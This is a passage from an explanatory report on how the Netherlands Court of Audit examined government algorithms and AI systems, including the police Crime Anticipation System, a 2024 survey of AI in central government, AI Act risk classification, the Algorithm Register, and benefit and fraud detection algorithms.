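The Benefits agency replied that its housing benefit algorithm was protected because it was part of a larger system whose general safeguards demonstrably worked. The Court considered general safeguards insufficient and wanted controls aimed at the algorithm itself. Both positions have some merit. General safeguards protect the algorithms within a system, but a general check does not show who can change the rules for housing benefit. The government later chose a general approach because it held that algorithms cannot be separated from other IT systems. It also knew of no incidents caused by poor IT management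 of algorithms.

Security problems extend beyond algorithms to government registers. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rijksoverheid beschermt persoonlijke data Nederlandse burgers en bedrijven onvoldoende* (2026) reported on 2 December that 23 registers at 15 organisations lacked many necessary safeguards.

The algorithms did better on privacy. Seven of the nine, or the processes around them, had a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The identity office and the police had none. The office carried one out after the audit and found no serious obstacle to using the software in the short term, while the police said they did not need one.

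### What it costs to switch an algorithm off

The Court also warned that stopping an algorithm has disadvantages. It cited two algorithms that it had considered auditing but found were no longer in use.

One of the nine algorithms was the risk model from the childcare benefits scandal. The Benefits agency used it from April 2013 to July 2020 to select applications for manual checks, and stopped because the model did not comply with the GDPR. The model put the riskiest applications first and adjusted the number selected to the staff available. Without it, the agency needed more people to do the checks.

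The other was a risk scan for personal care budgets, which people use to buy their own care. The Social Insurance Bank tested it in 2019 to alert municipalities to possible misuse. The results were promising, but the health minister halted the pilot because a national version needed a change in the law. By early 2022 the government still had not said whether it would propose that change. In the meantime, the bodies that provide the budgets missed signals of misuse and did much of the work by hand.

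The Court did not estimate the money or time lost to either decision. The examples also do not show that the government should have kept the algorithms running, since one broke privacy law and the other lacked a legal basis for national use.

### The government's response

Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, called the Court's judgement firm and promised to address the shortcomings. She asked the ministries to have their information and privacy officers examine whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms in the meantime. The answers reassured her, and all six stayed in use. The officers worked for the audited ministries and organisations, so their review was not independent. The police did not name such an officer in their reply.

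Some organisations disputed the Court's conclusions. The Social Insurance Bank argued that the framework was mainly meant for self-learning algorithms and AI, while its pension algorithm followed fixed rules. This argument is not very convincing, because three other simple algorithms passed the same test. The Court answered that it had based its requirements on existing standards and laws.

The Netherlands Court of Audit called the replies of the police and the migration directorate "particularly worrying" and wanted the responsible minister to make both address the risks. The justice minister disagreed with this view of the police and pointed out that they had called the report useful and were working on every point.

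### The dispute over the Crime Anticipation System

The police algorithm was the Crime Anticipation System (Criminaliteits Anticipatie Systeem, CAS). The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* (2025) describes how it worked. CAS divided a local team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, it counted the incidents of a certain type in or around it over a 12-week period and the known suspects of that type of crime who lived nearby. Logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of an event, converted these counts into the chance of another incident in the near future. The team saw the riskiest squares on a map, which staff combined with other information to recommend where to send officers.

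The Court found that the police did not check CAS for bias, had no DPIA and had weak IT controls. They had also collected nationality data that they did not use in the calculations. The Court's main worry about bias was that old records could distort the forecasts if officers had checked some neighbourhoods more intensively than others.

The police objected that CAS posed a low risk because it made forecasts about areas and no decisions about individuals. They also argued that the Court had tested it against the wrong law. The GDPR does not cover this kind of police work, which falls under the Police Data Act (Wet politiegegevens). The justice minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, defended the second objection in November 2022 in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Mutluer, Van Baarle and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2022), her answers to two members of parliament. She argued that the two laws could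 not both apply, and that nobody could predict what the Court would have found under the right one.

Her example was the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The Police Data Act also requires one in certain circumstances, but this rule took effect when CAS was already in use, and the police then concluded that CAS did not meet the conditions that make a DPIA mandatory. The objection is strongest here, because the Court gave the police a failing mark under a law that did not apply. But the police had assessed the risk themselves, so the objection does not prove that they were right to do without a DPIA.

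The objection is weaker for the surplus data. The minister acknowledged that some rules in the two laws are similar. After talking to the auditors, the police decided to block certain data on arrival instead of removing them later. The police also stopped receiving the percentage of residents with a non-Western background, which had come with a statistical dataset but had not been an input for CAS.

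Most of the other findings did not depend on the GDPR. The Court had based its IT requirements on security standards. The question about bias, in the part on model and data, concerns whether the algorithm works properly for everyone. Discrimination by the police would violate the Dutch constitution whichever privacy law applied. CAS would therefore very probably have failed even without the questions based on the GDPR.

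The minister's answers support this. In June 2022, in an earlier set of *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Mutluer, Van Baarle and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2022), she said that she had asked the police to check the model and data for bias again, and that she could not rule out indirect discrimination. In November she added that the crime reports might contain unintended bias.

She had other arguments for keeping CAS. The Court had rated 23 of the police's safeguards as fully effective, and in most of the remaining cases the police had taken measures but had not documented them well enough. Some members of parliament had read the published chart as showing that CAS met none of the requirements, so this was a fair correction, although an auditor cannot confirm undocumented measures.

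The police also relied mainly on crimes that the public had reported, to prevent a loop in which extra patrols recorded more crime and so attracted more patrols. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. The police were still investigating whether their own observations were mixed in with the public's reports, and the number of known suspects in an area probably depends partly on where officers have looked.

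CAS stayed in use for another three and a half years. By June 2024 the police had carried out a human rights impact assessment, according to an earlier version of the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* (2024). The police phased the system out from 1 December 2025 after an evaluation. The newspaper NRC reported on 24 February 2026 that they had done so quietly.

A new justice minister, Van Weel, explained the decision on 30 March in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (El Abassi and Van Weel, 2026), without mentioning the Court's audit. The minister said that the police had received no indications of actual discrimination, though CAS might have led to closer surveillance of some neighbourhoods. CAS had helped several teams, but its exact operational value was unclear. About a year and a half earlier, the police had begun to assess the legal, technical and ethical quality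 of their algorithms more systematically. They found that the criteria they had set for CAS no longer met current standards, and that fixing the shortcomings would take more effort than the system was worth.

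## What the government knows about its own AI systems

On 17 October 2024 the Court published *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, a survey of AI in central government. The auditors asked 70 organisations to list their AI systems and interviewed 11 of those organisations. They followed up blank fields in the forms but did not check whether the lists were correct or complete, and they did not test any systems. For the 2022 audit, by contrast, they had required documents as proof of every safeguard.

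The Court calls this type of study a focus investigation, which is short and topical and gives no verdicts or recommendations. It chose the organisations for their impact on citizens and businesses, and all of them replied. The results cover 69 organisations because the ministries of Economic Affairs and Agriculture answered together.

The Court used the AI Act's definition, under which an AI system infers from its input how to generate output such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. In practice, this meant algorithms that learn their instructions from data. A decision tree that follows the law to work out who is entitled to a benefit is an algorithm but not AI, because people wrote its rules. The survey also excluded military and national security systems, and officials' use of tools such as ChatGPT on personal accounts.

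This definition leaves out some algorithms that affect many people. According to a government letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the benefits agency uses automated rules taken from legislation to calculate €15.8 billion in benefits a year for 5.7 million households. The survey's total is also not comparable with the 86 algorithms in the 2021 inventory, which included hand-written rules but covered only the most important algorithms.

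### What the organisations reported

The organisations listed 433 systems. Of these, 120 were in use, 167 were experiments and 141 had ended, while the status of five was unknown. Forty organisations used AI, 15 were only experimenting with it, and 14 had no experience with it. The Court's percentages have different bases:

| Finding | Number | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | 120 (28%) | All 433 systems |
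| Systems without direct impact on citizens or businesses | 281 (65%) | All 433 systems |
| Systems in the Algorithm Register | 22 (5%) | All 433 systems |
| Systems whose owners did not know if they met expectations | 42 (35%) | 120 systems in use |
| Systems with no known risk assessment | 155 (54%) | 287 systems in use or experimental |
| Systems that their owners considered high risk | 30 (10%) | 287 systems in use or experimental |
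| Organisations with no more than three systems in use | 61 (88%) | 69 organisations |

The Netherlands Court of Audit's English summary mentions the 433 systems, then reports that 88% of the organisations use no more than three, and that the police have 23 and the Employee Insurance Agency (UWV) 10. The Dutch report makes clear that these figures count only systems in use. The UWV, for example, had another 19 in experiments. The 88% also includes the 29 organisations that used no AI. Of the 40 that did, 32 (80%) had no more than three systems.

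The most common use, with 124 systems, was processing information, such as transcribing interviews or removing names from documents. Another 82 systems helped with inspection and enforcement. The food safety authority, for instance, was experimenting with a system to predict fraudulent manure shipments, and the prison service was trying out a robot dog for searching cells. In total, 140 systems had a direct impact on citizens or businesses. The Court could not classify the remaining 12 from their descriptions.

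Organisations reported having made no risk assessment for 81 systems and did not know whether they had made one for another 74. The Court of Audit's summary omits this distinction and says that organisations had made none for more than half of the systems. Some organisations explained that an experiment was at too early a stage, or that a system used only public information. But a third of the systems that their owners considered high risk also lacked an assessment. The assessments ranged from a quick scan to a full data protection impact assessment, and the Court of Audit did not examine their quality.

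### The incentive to call a system low risk

The Court warned that organisations have an incentive not to classify their systems as high risk. Its argument follows from how the AI Act works:

1. The Act distinguishes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The level depends on what an organisation uses a system for.
2. The Act bans uses with an unacceptable risk. High-risk systems must meet strict requirements for risk management, data quality, transparency, accuracy and robustness, and a government body must also assess how its use of the system affects fundamental rights. With limited risk, an organisation only has to be open about its use of AI. With minimal risk, the Act adds no further duties.
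3. The developer is generally responsible for the classification. Government organisations had developed 115 of the 287 current systems entirely by themselves, so they classify systems that they must then bring into line with the rules.
4. A lower classification therefore saves them work.

The reasoning is sound, but the Court did not show that any organisation had acted on this incentive. The Court stated the incentive as a fact in its summary, but in the chapter on risk it wrote only that the rules "possibly" encourage lower classifications.

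Three organisations in the survey had systems for comparing fingerprints. One classified its system as minimal risk, one as limited risk and one as high risk. The difference could be due to self-interest, different uses of the same technology, or confusion, since several organisations had not yet made a final classification. One had provisionally classified all its relatively simple AI as minimal risk and expected some classifications to change.

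### Which rules of the AI Act apply

The Act's bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and also apply to government bodies. The organisations had identified two systems as prohibited. Neither was still in use, but a few interviewees were unsure whether their organisation had others. Rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025.

The transparency duties and the main high-risk duties were both originally due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, then postponed the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), these now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as assessing who may receive benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

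High-risk systems that the government already uses have longer to comply with the AI Act, unless they change significantly. The Court gave the deadline as August 2030, which is the Act's date for systems used by public authorities, but the government told parliament it was 31 December 2030. In the meantime, the GDPR and the government's security baseline apply to AI systems at every risk level.

### The government's answers to parliament

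The digital affairs committee of the House sent the government 82 questions about the survey. State Secretary Zsolt Szabó answered them on 8 November 2024, in a list the House published. He often replied that he had no access to the information the Court had collected. He could not list the 30 high-risk systems, describe the ones that performed worse than expected, or guarantee proper human involvement in the four high-risk examples in the report. He confirmed that the government must assess the risks before it uses AI, but he did not know to what extent organisations had done so.

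Szabó pointed out that the organisations had completed the survey quickly and that it was only a snapshot. The UWV, for example, had since removed three of the ten systems from its list, all AI components of widely used software such as Jira and Trello, and added two others. An organisation's total therefore depends partly on whether it counts every AI feature in its office software.

The answers also showed that the state secretary had little power. Each ministry was responsible for classifying its own systems and stopping any prohibited use. The state secretary offered ministries guidelines, a working group, a consultation hour and webinars. When the committee asked whether he could force a ministry to switch off an undesirable system, he answered that he could monitor and coordinate.

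The Act had no outside supervisor yet either. Szabó expected the necessary legislation to miss the EU's deadline of 2 August 2025 for appointing one. In the meantime, people harmed by a prohibited system could go to the civil courts. The lack of a supervisor strengthens the Court's argument about incentives, because nobody outside the organisations was checking their classifications under the Act.

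Szabó announced that the ministries would report on prohibited uses by the end of January 2025 and on high-risk systems in February. They had also promised to publish at least their high-risk systems in the Algorithm Register by the end of 2025.

### The Algorithm Register

The government opened the Algorithm Register in December 2022, almost two years after the Court recommended informing citizens about algorithms. The recommendation may have helped, but it was not the only cause. The government wrote in the letter about benefit calculations that it was working on a register in anticipation of the AI Act.

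Parliament kept pressing the government about algorithms, often after a scandal. In a committee debate on 17 April 2024, a member recalled the many motions on algorithms in previous years (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag CD van 17 april 2024*, 2024). A month earlier, the House had adopted a motion calling for a compulsory algorithm check, named after the Dutch roadworthiness test for cars. The motion followed a debate about DUO, the student finance agency, whose fraud algorithm the Dutch Data Protection Authority later judged discriminatory.

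The Court's influence is easier to see in how organisations manage their algorithms. In its Algorithm Register entry on childcare benefit, the benefits agency writes that the conditions in its quality framework come from the Court.

The publication requirements for organisations are less clear. The Court described national policy as requiring all AI systems with a significant impact to be in the Register by the end of 2025. When the committee asked Szabó about this target, he repeated the narrower promise about high-risk systems and only recommended registration for other inspection systems. The AI Act separately requires developers to enter high-risk systems in a public EU database.

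The survey's 5% figure makes the Register look emptier than it was, because many of the 433 systems did not need an entry. They were experiments, had ended or had no direct effect on citizens. Szabó was right that the figure does not show what share of the required entries was missing, but he could not give that share himself because he had no complete list of the systems that belonged in the Register.

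For the same reason, the number of entries in 2026 does not show how complete the Register is. Progress has been uneven even within the Finance ministry. When Customs finished publishing its 48 impactful algorithms, the benefits agency had published only five of its 26 groups of such algorithms. The agency attributed the delay to new development work and a lack of staff.

Entries in the Algorithm Register can be useful. *KOT scheme*, which the benefits agency last changed on 8 June 2026, describes algorithms in the compensation scheme for parents affected by the childcare benefits scandal. It explains what they do and lists two impact assessments, one on privacy and one on human rights. But the agency has not registered one of its algorithms, which it uses to find parents who may need help.

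### The algorithm for offering parents help

Parents who receive too much childcare benefit, often because their income, family situation or childcare hours changed during the year, have to pay it back. After the benefits scandal, the government promised better service, and the benefits agency began to offer personal guidance to parents who were likely to face large repayments. The agency finds these parents with an algorithm called Persoonlijk begeleiden (personal guidance).

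The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2024 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2025), part of the May 2025 accountability audit, describes the history of a model that predicted which parents would have trouble repaying. A government agency introduced the model in 2020, soon stopped it because privacy safeguards were missing, and restarted it in 2021. An evaluation then showed that the model gave too little weight to what parents could afford, so the agency was offering help to some who could easily repay.

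In 2022 the agency replaced the predictions with a simple search. It ranks parents by how many repayments they have outstanding and takes into account what they can afford. The current version does not learn from data, so it would not count as AI in the 2024 survey.

An adviser contacts the parents on the list and offers help. If they accept, the adviser explains why they have to repay and how to avoid it in future, corrects any wrong details if they agree, and can help them request a payment plan. Childcare organisations and other departments can also refer parents, but advisers estimated that 80% to 90% of their contacts came from the algorithm.

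The agency had approached 7,885 parents since 2022, and 1,841 had completed the process by June 2024. Advisers had made 1,086 changes to applications, which lowered the repayment in 536 cases and raised it in 296. The Court concluded that the algorithm was very valuable because it found parents the agency would otherwise have missed.

The Court then tested the algorithm against 55 risks from the 2021 framework and found that the agency did not control many of them well. The agency had no up-to-date data protection impact assessment, so the algorithm did not comply with the GDPR. The algorithm did not use discriminatory characteristics directly, but nobody had tested whether some groups were indirectly more or less likely to be offered help. Staff transferred parents' data between systems by hand. The agency also had no formal process for changing the algorithm and only a limited view of who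 had access to it.

The Court was especially worried about what happened to the information parents shared. The advisers work in supervision teams and often also have supervisory tasks. They store notes of their conversations in the agency's main benefits system, where colleagues who handle fraud or objections can read them. If a parent refuses a correction, the system records that too.

The Court could not rule out that information from the guidance would lead to a fraud investigation. For example, a mother might tell her adviser that her partner moved in three months ago because she wants to prevent a large debt. A fraud investigator could read the adviser's note as evidence that she had failed to report the change. The agency has good reason to record corrections, since it must pay the right amount, but it can do so without giving fraud staff access to every conversation. Parents who know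 about this access may also be less willing to accept help.

In June 2025 the House asked whether these risks had become reality. The Court replied, in answers published by the House, that it had not investigated this and that the House could ask the state secretary. The audit therefore contains no evidence that the agency has used a guidance conversation against a parent.

The agency acknowledged that it did not meet all the requirements for responsible use and had begun a programme to improve its algorithms. It gave this algorithm a lower priority, partly because the algorithm was meant to help people and partly because the agency wanted to develop a new predictive model. The Court of Audit disagreed with the first reason and considered safeguards just as important for an algorithm that offers help. The Court held the minister responsible but gave the algorithm only an "aandachtspunt" (point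 for attention) because it valued the guidance and the improvement programme. It expected the minister to control the risks better during 2025.

Dagblad010 reported that the agency was still using the unregistered algorithm, Persoonlijk begeleiden, in December 2026. The article, which cited the newspaper de Volkskrant, repeated the Court's concern about the conversation notes but did not describe a new test of the safeguards.

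### Other algorithms in the 2025 and 2026 audits

The same 2025 report covers an algorithm for detecting carousel fraud, in which a company in a chain of European businesses charges VAT and keeps it. The algorithm gives companies risk scores based on their tax returns and information about their directors. Specialists check the companies with the highest scores and pass suspicious cases to regional tax offices. In 2022 this process identified six fraudsters and, by the tax administration's estimate, prevented €522,000 in losses.

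The tax administration's algorithm for detecting carousel fraud had a clear purpose and results that staff could explain, but its privacy record was poor. The administration stopped it on 20 January 2021 because it broke the GDPR, then accepted the risks and restarted it seven days later. More than four years later, the algorithm still had no data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The administration had no plan to measure how much the algorithm helped. The known savings are small compared with the losses from carousel fraud in the Netherlands, which may be around €1.5 billion a year. However, the specialists told the Court that without the algorithm they would miss many cases or find them later.

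The accountability audit of May 2026 again included algorithms. *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026) calls for improvements to the algorithm that Customs uses for export controls, and rates the export control policy as "matig" (mediocre). The Algemene Rekenkamer's report on the Ministry of Justice and Security has a section on iTrechter, an algorithm used by the police. The digital affairs committee of the Tweede Kamer (House of Representatives) sent the Court questions about that year's audits of three ministries, including Justice and Security, and the House published the answers in June.
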